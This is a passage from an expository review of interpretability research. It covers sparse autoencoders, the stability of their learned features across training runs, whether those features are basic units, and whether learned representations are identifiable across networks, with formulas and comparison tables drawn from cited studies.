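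Some combinations of features may also never occur, such as one feature without another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always appear together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find a sparse code for another network's activations. They run a language model on a large body of text and record the activation $x$ at one point in the model. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths,

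$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}),$$

and its decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions to reconstruct the activation:

$$\hat x = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. In a "TopK" SAE, it keeps only the $k$ largest. In the original kind it is a ReLU, and training reduces

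$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ adds up the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

For example, suppose an SAE has feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) with a strength of 2 on the third feature, or with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 on the other two. The penalty is 2 for the first reconstruction and 2.8 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

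After training, researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and describe what those texts have in common, often with the help of another language model.

### Comparing two training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find a unique set of features. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing that made the matched directions most similar on average.

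They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

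Additional runs kept finding new features. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

These results show that training doesn't reliably find one code, but they don't rule out a best one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many imperfect solutions at which training can stop. If so, the best code could be unique but hard to find, like the key of a modern cipher. They also found that longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it, which suggests that the settings matter too.

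Too little data can also cause disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction with the smaller amounts of data was already close to that of the full-data SAE, so good reconstruction does not show that more data would leave the features unchanged. They also proved that the features must eventually agree as data increase if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, but both conditions are in doubt.

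Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that TopK SAEs can satisfy Hillar and Sommer's conditions. They tested this on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. The features TopK SAEs found had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

Runs agreed less when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 dictionary features for 80 true ones, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because several learned features could match the same true feature about equally well. Two runs can therefore disagree even when both are nearly right. With only 80 dictionary features for 800 true ones, the similarity to the true features was 0.75 and the similarity between runs was 0.60.

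On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, using 16,384 features and the training settings that gave the most agreement. The 0.80 is an average of similarity scores, not the share of features that the runs had in common, and about 17 per cent of the matched pairs scored below 0.58. Common features agreed much better than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the least.

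### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappeared. They counted a feature as present in another run if any of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. They called features stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if in at most 5 per cent. They also tried other types of SAE, all with 16,384 features.

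| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different training settings and measures of agreement, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

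The unstable features contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on what was left. Removing unstable features damaged the predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often use different axes for that region, as an observer could for the round cloud. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, eight active at a time. The 20 features that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run.

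The spark condition explains this split. With eight active features, it requires every group of 16 directions to be independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. The experiment shows that such crowding is enough to make features unstable, though real unstable features may have other causes.

Stability also helps detect features that come from the method rather than from what the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score highly, so a plausible description is weaker evidence than stability that the network learned a feature.

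One remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) instead changes the training method and proves that one version recovers the true features if the activations follow the paper's statistical model.

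### Whether the features are basic units

Even if every run found the same features, they might not be the ones the network uses. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Both reconstruct every input, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE because fewer of its features are active at once. Training could therefore produce a "blue square" feature on every run, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

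The directions of the six features are ambiguous too. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, both at full strength, we can add the same vector to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any activation. Inputs whose colours and shapes varied independently in strength would rule out both this change and the nine-feature dictionary. A researcher may be able to supply such inputs, but more recordings from the original kind of input would not help.

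Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAE features are combinations in this sense. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. Others overlapped with features already in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of those features at once. The researchers also compared two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

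They then trained a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 directions on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. As a test, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

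The parts found by the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions. These parts needn't be basic units either, because they come from another SAE with its own dictionary size and preference for sparsity. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and to test how the model's behaviour changes when they remove a feature or activate it alone.

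### Codes that networks share

The SAE comparisons all concern how to describe one network's activations. Other researchers ask a separate question, whether different networks have the same representations. For instance, if the activations of two networks both form round Gaussian clouds, they agree up to a rotation, but we still can't find the original axes in either.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a large family of networks must agree up to a linear map if they make the same predictions. We can see why in a model that predicts the next token. It turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, has another list $g(y)$ for each token $y$, and gives $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$. If we compare the probability of $y$ with that of some fixed token $y_0$, then

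$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

With enough varied tokens, these equations determine $f(x)$ once we know the differences on the right. A second model with the same probabilities has its own $f'$ and $g'$ that satisfy the same equations, so $f'(x) = Mf(x)$ for some fixed matrix $M$.

The matrix can rotate and stretch the representation in any reversible way, so the theorem doesn't identify any individual feature. The same ambiguity remained after researchers recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. The theorem also assumes identical predictions, which separately trained models don't make. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) adds that two networks could learn matching representations without recovering the true variables behind the data, since both could distort them in the same way.

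In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement between embedding models, which represent the meaning of a whole text as a list of numbers. Their method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both models have embedded. It maps both sets of embeddings into a common space, as methods for translating between languages without parallel texts do.

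To test the method, the researchers translated an embedding and ranked the second model's embeddings by their similarity to the result.

| Translation | Method | Average cosine similarity to the right embedding | Right embedding ranked first | Average rank of the right embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Granite to GTR | optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
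| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |
| Granite to GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

Optimal transport, the baseline, matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Its cosine similarity for GTE was nearly as high as vec2vec's, but it almost never ranked the right text first. The rankings are therefore much better evidence of a correct translation than the similarity score.

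If the embeddings formed round Gaussian clouds, no method could have found the right translation, because every rotation would have fitted equally well. The success of vec2vec shows that the two clouds have similar irregularities, which are enough to match individual texts. It doesn't show which directions in either cloud are features. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

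When two networks' representations match only up to a rotation, ICA may help identify particular directions they share. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, retraining a model gives nearly the same representation up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. Linear ICA can then resolve that transformation, except for the order and signs of the coordinates, and experiments on existing pre-trained models gave similar results. But linear ICA finds at most one direction per dimension. If the networks represent more features than they have dimensions, we would still lack a list of the features either one uses, even if the two agreed on every ICA direction.
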